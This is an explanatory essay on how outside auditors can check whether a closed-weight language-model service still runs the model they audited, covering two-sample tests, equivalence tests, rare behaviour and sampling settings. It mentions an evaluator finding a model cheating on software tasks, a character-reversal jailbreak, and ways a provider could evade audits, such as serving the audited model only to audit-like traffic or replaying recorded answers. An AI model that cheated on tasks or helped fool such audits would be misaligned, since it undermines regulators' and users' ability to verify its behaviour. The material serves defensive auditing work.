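# Building a trustworthy reference distribution for auditing a closed-weight language model

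## Why an outside auditor lacks a reference for a closed model

Auditing a language model means testing how it behaves, so that customers, regulators and the public don't have to rely on the developer's word alone. Most of the strongest models are closed-weight, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private and outsiders can use the model only through a service. The weights are the billions of numbers, produced by training, that determine what the model writes. An auditor without access to them has to draw conclusions about the model from tests of the service. Checking later whether the service still runs the audited model requires a trustworthy record of how that model behaved, which is hard to get for a closed-weight model.

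Suppose an evaluator tests a model in March and publishes her findings that it refuses nearly all requests for help with malware and sometimes cheats on programming tasks. In September, a regulator asks her whether those findings still apply to the service the public is using under the same name. She can send the service a few hundred prompts and read the answers, but their wording will differ from the March answers even if the model hasn't changed. She therefore has to decide what to compare the new answers with and how much difference is too much.

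Real evaluators start from much the same position. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, through an interface that OpenAI provided. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR detected more cheating on its software tasks than it had for any public model tested with the same setup, but a little further training might change such a finding. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the American and British government institutes a second checkpoint with reduced refusals and "a representative launch checkpoint", wording that allows for some difference from the released model. After incidents in outside cybersecurity tests, OpenAI wrote that the reduced-safeguard configurations involved "did not reflect ordinary deployment". There are good reasons to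 test a model with its safeguards off, but the *audited model* (the exact weights and settings behind the findings) can then differ from the *deployed service* from the first day. The deployed service is everything that answers ordinary users: weights, sampling settings, filters, the routing of requests, and the system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's text.

### Why one model gives many answers

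A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring tokens. With three candidate tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, the top one has a probability of 67% at temperature 1, 87% at temperature 0.5 and 51% at temperature 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%.

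The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and that distribution can stay fixed while the sampled answers vary. The distribution is too large to write out, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of just twenty tokens. An auditor sees only a finite sample of answers, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts to a service and receive its outputs.

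Setting the temperature to zero does not quite remove the variation. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on AI verification that the research organization FAR.AI held with the Center for AI Safety, points out that graphics chips can get different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. The provider, meaning whoever runs the service, can also shift the distribution without changing the weights, by editing the system prompt.

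### The two links

Let P be the output distribution of the audited model and Q that of the deployed service. The evaluator wants to know whether Q equals P, but in September she may have no way to sample from P. She can instead collect samples from some *reference distribution* R and compare them with samples from the service using a two-sample test, which tests whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution.

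Her conclusion then depends on two links. The reference must come from the audited model (R = P), and the deployed service must match the reference (Q = R). Evidence for the first link is called provenance, and the two-sample test provides none. Suppose the developer replaced the model in April and in September gives the evaluator "reference outputs" from the replacement. The test will correctly find no difference, but the March findings may no longer apply to the service. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the reference outputs come from the audited weights but were sampled at the wrong temperature, the test may flag a service that hasn't changed.

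With open weights, the evaluator can make sure that her reference outputs come from the model she audited. In March she downloads the weights, audits that copy and records its hash, a short digest that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters the file. In September she loads the same file and draws as many reference outputs as she likes, on any prompt, including new ones. She still has to test the service, because the provider may be tempted to substitute a smaller model, or a quantized one, whose weights it has stored at lower precision to save money (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*). But she can compare the service with the same model she audited.

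When the weights are closed, an auditor has her March transcripts, the name of the model and whatever the developer tells her. The transcripts are valuable because they come from whatever model she tested, but they only cover prompts she chose six months ago, and she cannot add to them.

An auditor can rely on a model's name only as far as the developer's policy allows. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that each model ID maps to one fixed snapshot and that updated weights ship under a new ID, but outsiders cannot check this. Even if Anthropic keeps the promise, the output distribution can change, because the promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that updates to these parts occasionally produce minor differences in behavior. *Trust from afar*, a study of how to test remote models, starts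 from the same problem. Audits assume that users are getting the model the provider claims to serve, and API access alone gives no way to verify it.

### Whom the auditor suspects

How good a reference has to be depends on who might have changed the model. The easiest case is a reseller, a company or individual who sells access to someone else's model. Resellers can profit from *model substitution* (serving a different or altered model under the claimed model's name) by charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one. To check a reseller, the auditor can get a good reference by sending the same prompts to the developer's official API at around the same time.

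Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) carried out an audit of this kind in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They studied what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in regions where the developers do not sell them. Among 2,113 papers with public code at two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that called a language-model API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the same addresses and found 17 services, which appear in 187 research papers. They tested only three of the 17, between September and December 2025, with eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one service).

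Their main tool was LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of queries and finds the known model with the most similar answers. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Three more matched the right name but gave answers unusually far from the official version's. GPT-4o-mini at one service looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and at two services requests for DeepSeek-Reasoner got answers resembling those of its non-reasoning counterpart. Failures ranged from two of eight endpoints at the best service to five of eight at the worst.

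Zhang and colleagues also ran a two-sample test between each service and the official API on up to four sets of prompts. They found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. At the 5% significance level they used, about three would be expected by chance if all the services were honest.

These tools were tested on six purpose-built endpoints, three honest and three dishonest. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of trials and missed substitutions in 5%. The two-sample test had a false alarm rate of 4.67% but missed 18.67% of substitutions.

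Some individual results still need care. At two services, fingerprinting identified GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, but accuracy on a mathematics competition fell by at most 7.78 percentage points, and a model that small should do far worse. The two-sample test did find that GPT-5's outputs at both services differed from the official ones, so something had probably changed, but the fingerprint may well have identified the wrong model. At one service, Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points below the official API on the same competition, yet the two-sample test on the same prompts found no difference, so a pass can simply mean that the test was too weak.

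Gemini-2.5-flash is the study's most instructive model for an auditor. Fingerprinting identified it correctly at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions dropped from 83.82% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers ran the genuine weights but cut or switched off the reasoning budget. The study also tested FlipAttack, a jailbreak that disguises a harmful request by reversing its characters. The official model had a harmfulness score of 0.90, compared with about 0.67 for the resold ones. An evaluator who had bought access from a reseller would have reported a safer model than the one Google was serving.

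Results from three popular services cannot show how common substitution is among resellers generally. A more important limit for the evaluator in September is that the official API is a reference only for what the developer serves that day. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fine-tune their official models without disclosing it. Even if every reseller matched the official API perfectly, she would not know whether the developer was serving the March model.

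A developer may change a model without notice and mean no harm by it. In May 2025, programmers found that a Gemini model name ending in the date 03-25 now led to a newer model, dated 05-06. In a forum post titled *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one of them conceded that Google's documentation allowed changes to preview models but argued that a date implies a fixed snapshot. Google had not really hidden the switch, as one reply reproduced a response from the service that gave the newer model's name in a version field. But according to the post, the maintainers of the Aider benchmark had found an error in their published cost figures for the older model and could no longer rerun it. When the developer means no harm, an auditor can use outputs from before the change as a reference, if somebody saved them.

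A developer who sets out to deceive the auditor is a much harder problem. The developer could serve the audited model to accounts and prompts that look like an audit, and a different model to everyone else. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. In a related case, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 benchmark results from an internal build instead of the public one, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the company had fudged the results. Old transcripts offer limited protection because a developer who recognizes the old prompts can send them to the old model. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule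 out switching at audit time.

Not every audit has to withstand deception by the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that holds up against deception. An auditor who trusts the developer but doubts the reseller can use one of the lower levels.

### Where a reference can come from

A reference gets its authority from a source outside the test, called its *anchor*, and an auditor of a closed-weight model can use several kinds. She can save API outputs during the audit and compare later outputs with them. She can store a compact baseline, such as the probabilities the model gives to a few chosen tokens, which lowers the cost of frequent checks. The provider can generate reference outputs and vouch for them, which makes them as reliable as the provider. The developer can place the audited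 weights in escrow with a trusted party, who draws fresh samples on request without revealing the weights. The provider can also run the model on protected hardware that signs a statement of which code and weights it has loaded, so that the auditor relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

Finally, the provider can give a cryptographic proof that a particular set of weights produced an answer. Computing such proofs has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, though researchers have been narrowing the gap over the past two years.

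## What a two-sample test on text can show

Suppose the evaluator has a reference sample she trusts, and in September she sends the same prompts to the service. A two-sample test estimates the distance between the distributions behind the two sets of answers. It then checks how often chance alone would produce an estimate that large.

### The null hypothesis

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set the problem up for language models as follows. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and a maximum answer length. For each prompt x, the reference gives an answer y with probability P(y | x), and the service gives it with probability Q(y | x). (If the reference really comes from the audited model, then R = P, and one letter will do for both.) She collects N answers from each side under the same sampling settings. The *null hypothesis* is that the two distributions are equal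 on the chosen prompts:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every answer y and every chosen prompt x

If the test rejects this hypothesis, it flags the service. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it flags an honest service that hasn't changed. The auditor sets this rate in advance, usually at 5%, though the chance of at least one false alarm grows if she repeats the test every week. *Power* is the probability that the test flags a service that differs from the reference. She can't set the power the same way, because it depends on how the service differs, which she doesn't know.

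The hypothesis concerns only the chosen prompts. If they all ask for continuations of encyclopedia articles, the hypothesis holds as long as the service continues those articles as it did before, even if it now responds differently to requests for malware.

### Measuring the distance

Gao and colleagues measure distance with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed into a general method for comparing samples. It starts from a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two answers are. Let y and y′ be two independent answers from P, and z and z′ two independent answers from Q. With E standing for the average over such draws, the squared MMD is

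MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

The formula compares the similarity of answers within each pile to the similarity across piles. If P and Q are the same, an answer resembles those in the other pile as much as those in its own, and the terms cancel to zero.

Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no". The reference model outputs "yes" 70% of the time and the service 50% of the time. The kernel is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. An answer from the reference model matches one from the service with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. The squared MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

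Gretton and colleagues show that, with this kernel, the squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences in probability. The two models differ by 0.2 on "yes" and by 0.2 on "no", so this shorter calculation also gives 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

Exact matching breaks down on longer text. Twenty-five prompts with answers of 50 tokens allow more than 10²⁵⁶ combinations of prompt and answer, so a few hundred samples may not contain a single exact match. Gao and colleagues instead use a kernel based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

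k(y, y′) = the number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

The kernel scores two answers by counting the positions where their tokens match, so "The cat sat down" and "The cat lay down" score 3 if each word is one token. The test pads short answers to a common length, rescales the kernel so that every answer has a similarity of 1 with itself, and compares answers only when they respond to the same prompt.

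The Hamming kernel makes much better use of small samples. When Gao and colleagues tried to detect a 4-bit version of a model with ten answers per prompt, the exact-match kernel had a power of 5% and the Hamming kernel 93%. But the Hamming MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position, not on which tokens appear together. For example, one model might answer "Paris, France" and "Rome, Italy" equally often, while another answers "Paris, Italy" and "Rome, France" equally often. Both name each city and each country half the time, so the Hamming MMD between them is zero even though they never give the same answer.

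Other kernels don't have this gap. One compares all the substrings that two answers share, and with enough samples it would detect any difference between the two distributions. But it is slow to compute, and with few samples it was worse at detecting differences than the Hamming kernel.

### From a distance to a verdict

The auditor has only samples from P and Q, so she estimates the squared MMD by averaging the kernel over pairs of answers, leaving out the comparison of each answer with itself. If seven of ten reference answers and five of ten service answers are "yes", the estimate is −0.02. The true value can't be negative, but an estimate from a small sample can. To interpret this estimate, she needs to know what estimates to expect when nothing has changed.

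The auditor can run a permutation test without collecting more samples. She pools all twenty answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and computes the distance between the groups again. She repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the original one, and she rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 5%.

Here the pile holds twelve "yes" and eight "no". Only an even split, with six "yes" on each side, gives a smaller distance than the real one, and 35% of shuffles produce it. The p-value is therefore 0.65, so these ten answers from each side are no evidence of a change. With a hundred answers from each side and the same proportions, 70 "yes" against 50, the estimate is 0.071. About 0.6% of shuffles give an estimate at least that large, so she rejects the hypothesis of no change.

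The procedure works because the answers are *exchangeable* under the null hypothesis. All twenty come from the same distribution, so every arrangement of the labels "reference" and "service" is equally likely. The real arrangement therefore lands among the most extreme 5% only 5% of the time. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that this gives the test exactly the false-alarm rate the auditor chose, for any sample size and any kernel.

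For most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues drew a thousand fresh pairs of samples from the reference model and measured the distance between the two samples in each pair, instead of shuffling. That is easy with open weights, but an auditor with a fixed set of March transcripts can't draw fresh samples, so she has to shuffle. When Gao and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with shuffling, on two models, they found similar power.

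### How much the test detects

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues tested five models from the Llama and Mistral families. Each of the 25 prompts contained 100 characters from a Wikipedia article in one of five languages and asked the model to continue for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They compared each model at full precision (32 bits per weight), which served as the reference, with copies at 16, 8 or 4 bits per weight and with a watermarked copy. Watermarking nudges a model's word choices so that its owner can recognize the text later. With ten answers per prompt, or 250 in all, the median power was 77.4%.

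The test was much weaker against the 16-bit copies, but this matters little because many honest providers run models at 16 bits. A bigger problem is that the test's power varied widely around the median. It always caught the 8-bit copy of Llama-3 70B, but it caught the 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, which is hardly more than the false-alarm rate. For Gemma-2 9B, a Google model added later, the test caught even the 4-bit copy only 12% of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also reports that on smaller models, the test's power against quantization stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%.

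The choice of prompts matters just as much. In one set of trials, the test had 100% power against an 8-bit copy when all the prompts were in French and 11% when they were all in English. An auditor can't know in advance which prompts will reveal a change, so a varied set is safer.

The evaluator with her March findings has more reason to worry about further training than about quantization, and the test results for further training are more encouraging. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 extra examples at a low learning rate. After one pass through the data, which took only 42 weight updates, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the extra examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. A small update can evidently cause detectable changes in a model's responses to unrelated prompts, although this isn't guaranteed.

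Most of these figures come from comparing tokens. Commercial services often return plain text, and an outsider may not know how a closed model splits text into tokens, so she usually has to compare characters. Fifty tokens become about a thousand characters, and power falls. For Llama-3 8B it fell as follows:

| What the test compares | Answers per prompt | Watermarked copy | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
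|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Characters | 10 | 62% | 38% | 30% |
| Characters | 50 | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The bottom row shows that she can regain the power by collecting more answers, but only if she can add to both samples. If she saved only ten answers per prompt in March, she can't add forty more to the reference.

Even when comparing text character by character, the test distinguished the Llama models from entirely different models, including GPT-4o and Gemma, in every trial. It did worse within the Llama family, with power as low as 53% for one pair. A developer who quietly replaces a closed model will probably use a close relative, so the evaluator should expect the harder case.

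In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, which between them served four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as legitimate, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. They flagged 11: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Auditing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that Together did not see the results before publication.

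These figures describe services from more than two years ago, and one of the nine companies, Anyscale, withdrew its endpoints during the study. They still show that undisclosed differences were common among well-known providers at the time, and that an outsider with a good reference could find them cheaply.

### What a rejection means

A rejection is evidence that the two distributions differ, but it doesn't show what caused the difference or whether it matters.

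Some of the 2024 endpoints had also answered programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, so Gao and colleagues could compare the test's verdicts with the quality of the code. The full-precision Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% of the problems, Perplexity's version 6%, and Fireworks' version 68%. The test flagged both providers' versions on these problems in every trial. Across all the comparisons, a larger MMD tended to go with a larger gap in accuracy, but the relationship was moderate (R² = 0.392), and some services that differed from the reference scored higher than it did. Gao and colleagues suggest treating a large distance as a reason to read the answers by hand, which seems right.

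The size of the distance doesn't reliably indicate the cause either. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was as far from the reference as GPT-3.5-Turbo was, but Perplexity may have used a lower temperature rather than a different model. Its answers were less varied than the reference's, and several continuations of one passage named the same publisher and year. A lower temperature would have that effect, and in simulations the test detected a drop in temperature from 1 to 0.5 every time.

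A two-sample test can flag a service for a trivial reason. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared a Mistral model on Hugging Face's inference service with a copy on their own hardware. The Hamming test flagged the service in 100% of trials. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character one place to the left and removed nearly all the matches. When they put the space back, the rate fell to 21%. For comparison, the same test flagged their own copy in 14% of trials when they moved it to a different graphics chip.

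Zhu and colleagues propose a different test, which gave the right result despite the missing space. It computes the probability of each answer's tokens under the reference model, then checks whether the service's answers rank among the reference model's own as they would if both came from the same model. This requires the reference model's weights, so an auditor of a closed model can't run the test herself.

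An auditor can loosen the Hamming test so that it flags fewer honest providers, but this reduces its power. Honest providers differ in their temperatures, default system prompts and other settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) calibrated an MMD test to allow for such differences, and the test then never detected a provider that sent 10% of 200 requests to a cheaper model.

An evaluator who cares about one behavior can build it into the kernel. For example, she can label each answer as a refusal or not and use a kernel that equals 1 when two labels match. This is equivalent to the yes/no example, so a rejection means that the refusal rate has changed, but the test can't detect any other change.

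### What a pass means

A service can pass the test even when it has changed. In the ten-answer example, the true difference between the service and the reference was 20 percentage points, but the p-value was 0.65.

In a less artificial case from the 2024 audit, all of Together's endpoints passed even though the company had disclosed that it used quantization. Gao and colleagues also measured how often their full procedure, with its two acceptable references and stricter threshold, would catch copies they had quantized themselves. It caught every 4-bit copy, but it never caught the 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B and caught the 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B only 12% of the time. A pass by a small model was therefore good evidence against 4-bit weights but almost no evidence against 8-bit ones. An auditor who reports a pass should say which changes her test would probably have caught, as Gao and colleagues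 did.

To show that two distributions are close, the auditor has to turn the test around. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, start from the hypothesis that the distributions differ by at least some tolerance θ:

H₀: MMD(P, Q) ≥ θ

Now a rejection is evidence that the distance is *smaller* than θ, and the chance of declaring two distributions equivalent when they aren't is at most 5%. With too few samples, this test fails to show equivalence, whereas an ordinary test would have passed the service. Liu and Gandy point out that as samples grow very large, an ordinary test will eventually flag differences too small to matter.

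One of their tests uses resampling to estimate how far each sample might be from the distribution it came from. They add this estimate to the measured distance and conclude that the distributions are equivalent only if the total is below θ. They also tried a simpler method based on a normal approximation, but it led to a finding of equivalence too often when θ was small.

The auditor still has to choose θ, and it is hard to say what an MMD of 0.1 means for refusals or cheating. It is easier to set a tolerance for a specific behavior. Suppose the audited model refused 225 of 250 dangerous requests in March, and the service refuses 225 of 250 in September. The standard method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise in the refusal rate larger than the tolerance and one to rule out a fall larger than the tolerance. With these numbers, the auditor can rule out a change of more than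 about 4.4 percentage points in either direction. With 18 refusals out of 20 both times, she could rule out only changes of more than about 16 points. An ordinary test would pass the service in both cases, without showing that the larger sample gives much stronger evidence.

*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, shows that a model can pass an equivalence test even when an ordinary test finds a difference. It treats a model's scores in the two languages as equivalent if they are within 10 points of each other, and 12 models met that standard. For four of the 12, which *NOLLI* calls "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent", an ordinary test also found a real difference of at most 4.8 points between the languages.

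Anyone who picks a tolerance after seeing the data can pick one the data meet. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, avoids this by publishing the smallest tolerance its data support. An auditor could do the same, reporting "no more than 4.4 points" and letting the regulator judge whether that is good enough.

Like an ordinary two-sample test, an equivalence test cannot show which model produced the reference outputs. If the reference outputs and the audited outputs both come from the same replacement model, they will pass the test given enough data.

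### Behavior too rare to sample

The most important findings in a safety audit often concern rare behaviors. Suppose the evaluator checks her 250 September answers for some dangerous behavior and finds none. If the behavior has probability p in each answer, the chance of seeing none in 250 is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate on her prompts is below about 1.2%, but she can't rule out a rate of 1 in 100.

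Now suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The chance that the behavior appears at all in 250 answers is 1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰, or about 2.5%. It would take about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A service that handles ten million such requests a day would produce it about a thousand times a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also warn that a model may seem safe in a small test and still reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests.

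A distance computed over whole answers is even less sensitive than a count. Suppose the audited model showed the behavior in 1 answer in 10,000 and the replacement shows it in 1 in 100. A reader who knew what to look for would probably notice, since 250 answers from the replacement would contain two or three cases on average. But if the evaluator labels each answer by whether it shows the behavior, the squared MMD between the two models is about 0.0002, compared with 0.08 in the yes/no example. With a kernel that compares whole texts, she would also have to distinguish those two or three answers from the ordinary variation in the others.

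Williams and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most evaluations provide little information about how often a model will misbehave in use, partly because their prompts are unrepresentative. They simulate realistic conversations and estimate the rate from those. They found that public chat data can serve as the starting point, so outsiders could use the method too. However, the method still counts cases in a sample, and Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that it loses precision when events become rare enough. The expected number of cases is the sample size times the rate, so 250 answers would contain an expected 0.025 cases of a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

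Eshra and colleagues get around this by approaching the behavior in stages. They generate random prompts, keep those that bring the model closest to the behavior, create variations on them and repeat, tracking how unlikely each stage was. They could estimate the probability of extremely long outputs with as few as 200 queries, though only for artificial prompts that don't represent real use. Because each new batch of prompts depends on the model's previous answers, the evaluator can run the method on the September service but not on her March transcripts. Unless she also ran it in March, she has nothing to compare the result with.

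There is a measure of distance that would settle the matter. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of answers:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

In the yes/no example, the total variation distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. A behavior is a set of answers, such as all those containing working malware. If the evaluator knew that the distance on her prompts was at most ε, she would know that no behavior on those prompts had become more or less likely by more than ε, including behaviors that nobody had thought to check. But the bound would have to be very tight to help with rare behaviors. An ε of 1% still allows a behavior's probability to rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100.

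A small MMD does not imply a small total variation distance. The models that disagree about Paris and Rome have a Hamming MMD of zero and a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible. With exact matching, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, but it can still be tiny for very different distributions if a model has many possible answers. If a model picks evenly among a million answers and its replacement picks evenly among only half of them, the total variation distance is 0.5, but the squared MMD is one millionth because it sums the squares of a million tiny differences.

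Gretton and colleagues prove that no two-sample test can guarantee to detect every difference at a fixed sample size, so a better kernel would not solve the problem. Their proof is easy to adapt to an audit. Suppose a provider records 62,500 (250 squared) answers from the audited model to a single prompt, then switches the model off and replies to that prompt with answers picked at random from the recording. About 61% of the time, a sample of 250 replies will contain no recorded answer twice, which makes it indistinguishable from 250 fresh answers from the model. If the model almost never gives the same answer twice, the total variation distance between the model and the recording is close to 1, yet most of the time the auditor would have no evidence of the switch.

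Nobody is likely to run a service this way, and an auditor who is willing to assume that the service differs only in ordinary ways, such as quantization or further training, can learn a lot from 250 answers. She needs another kind of evidence for rare behavior. If she could establish that the service runs the March weights with the March settings, her findings would carry over to it, even for rare behavior and prompts she never tried.

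## Matching the reference to how the service runs

To show that the service still runs the March model, the evaluator needs to match the March settings as well as the March weights. Otherwise a two-sample test can flag a service that runs the right weights.

### How settings change the answers

Besides setting a temperature, many services truncate the distribution by discarding unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. In the earlier example with tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at temperature 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. With top-p set to 0.9, the third token drops out and the other two rise to 73% and 27%. Any answer that needs a discarded token becomes impossible, so an evaluator who samples without truncation may find rare behavior that the public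 service can't produce.

Penalties discourage the model from repeating itself. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared. With a penalty of 1.5, the top token in the example would fall from 67% to 31% once the model had used it.

A system prompt changes the model's input, so it can affect every answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, added system prompts to five open models without changing the weights. The Hamming test wrongly reported a substitution 67% of the time, and the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues did so 53% of the time.

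An auditor may not know that a setting is in force. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five inference engines, the programs that run a model and return its text, with a standard reference implementation. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and always took the most probable token. Yet a small version of DeepSeek R1 solved 78.47% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems on the reference implementation and 61.87% on the Ollama engine. Ollama applied a repetition penalty by default and added an extra start token to the prompt. Turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points, and removing the token raised it by 7.35. The model's vulnerability to jailbreaks also varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines, so a safety finding can depend on the engine too.

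Small rounding differences remain even when every setting matches. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in commercial services to batching. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Graphics chips add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so the answer an auditor receives depends slightly on how many other people are using the service.

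To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a speed test on a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds to do what the ordinary software did in 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics chips can also change the answers, especially for models that reason at length.

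Rounding matters most at temperature zero, where the software always picks the top token. In one run from *BlockLock* (2026), a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of two tokens and altered the rest of the answer. At temperature 1, the same change would only move two evenly matched tokens from 50% each to about 53% and 47%. An auditor comparing distributions is therefore better off sampling at an ordinary temperature than hoping for identical answers at zero.

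Providers can also change how the software draws tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced a watermark for future models, with older ones to follow over the coming months. The software will draw each word using a secret key and the few preceding words instead of an ordinary random number generator. Anthropic found no effect on the quality of the text. But answers to the same prompt all begin from the same words, so the key may push them toward the same choices. Repeated answers could then vary less than those in an older reference, even though the weights are the same.

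### What counts as the same model

Some services openly use a second model for certain requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check for possible misuse. If they flagged a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the service told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

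Anthropic also released the model underlying Fable 5 to selected organizations as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. The two have the same weights, but they are very different for someone who wants help with a cyberattack. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks.

The meaning of "the same model" should depend on the finding. Suppose the evaluator had audited a service like Fable 5. Her finding that it refuses requests for malware describes the weights and classifiers together, so she should compare the whole service. Her finding that the model sometimes cheats on programming tasks is mostly about the weights, so she should compare only the main model's answers. Anthropic reasons similarly when it infers that Fable 5's alignment will resemble Mythos 5's because the two share an underlying model.

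Even programming prompts can go to a different model. Three weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a stricter classifier in response to a reported way around the safeguards. It acknowledged that the change would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some programming prompts that Fable 5 had answered in early June would therefore go to Opus 4.8 in July, under the same model name.

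By October, biology requests were going to a newer model, Opus 5, while cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. An August update to the biology classifier reached Anthropic's own platforms before those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so for a while the answer to a biology question could depend on where the customer had bought access.

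An auditor can sort the answers by model if the service labels them. Anthropic's apps show which model answered, and after a switch to Opus, the conversation stays there until the user switches back. The API returns a stop reason instead of switching models, unless the customer sets up switching, so the same prompt can get an Opus answer in the app and no answer through the API. The classifiers also check files, search results and earlier messages, so a question that passes in one conversation may fail in another.

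The evaluator should report how often requests are blocked or rerouted, and compare the main model's answers only on prompts that it answered both times. Otherwise a stricter classifier could look like a change in the weights.

Labels do not help when a provider conceals a restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, then retreated from the policy after a backlash that began within hours of the release. The help page now lists a narrow set of language-model development tasks among those for which the service visibly falls back to Opus. An auditor who tested such tasks on release day could have mistaken the restriction for a weakness of the model.

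### Allowing for several configurations

An auditor who doesn't know exactly how a service runs can list the configurations she would accept. Call this list C, and let P_c be the output distribution of the audited weights under configuration c. She then tests a *composite null*, which allows the service to use any configuration on the list:

H₀: Q = P_c for at least one configuration c in C

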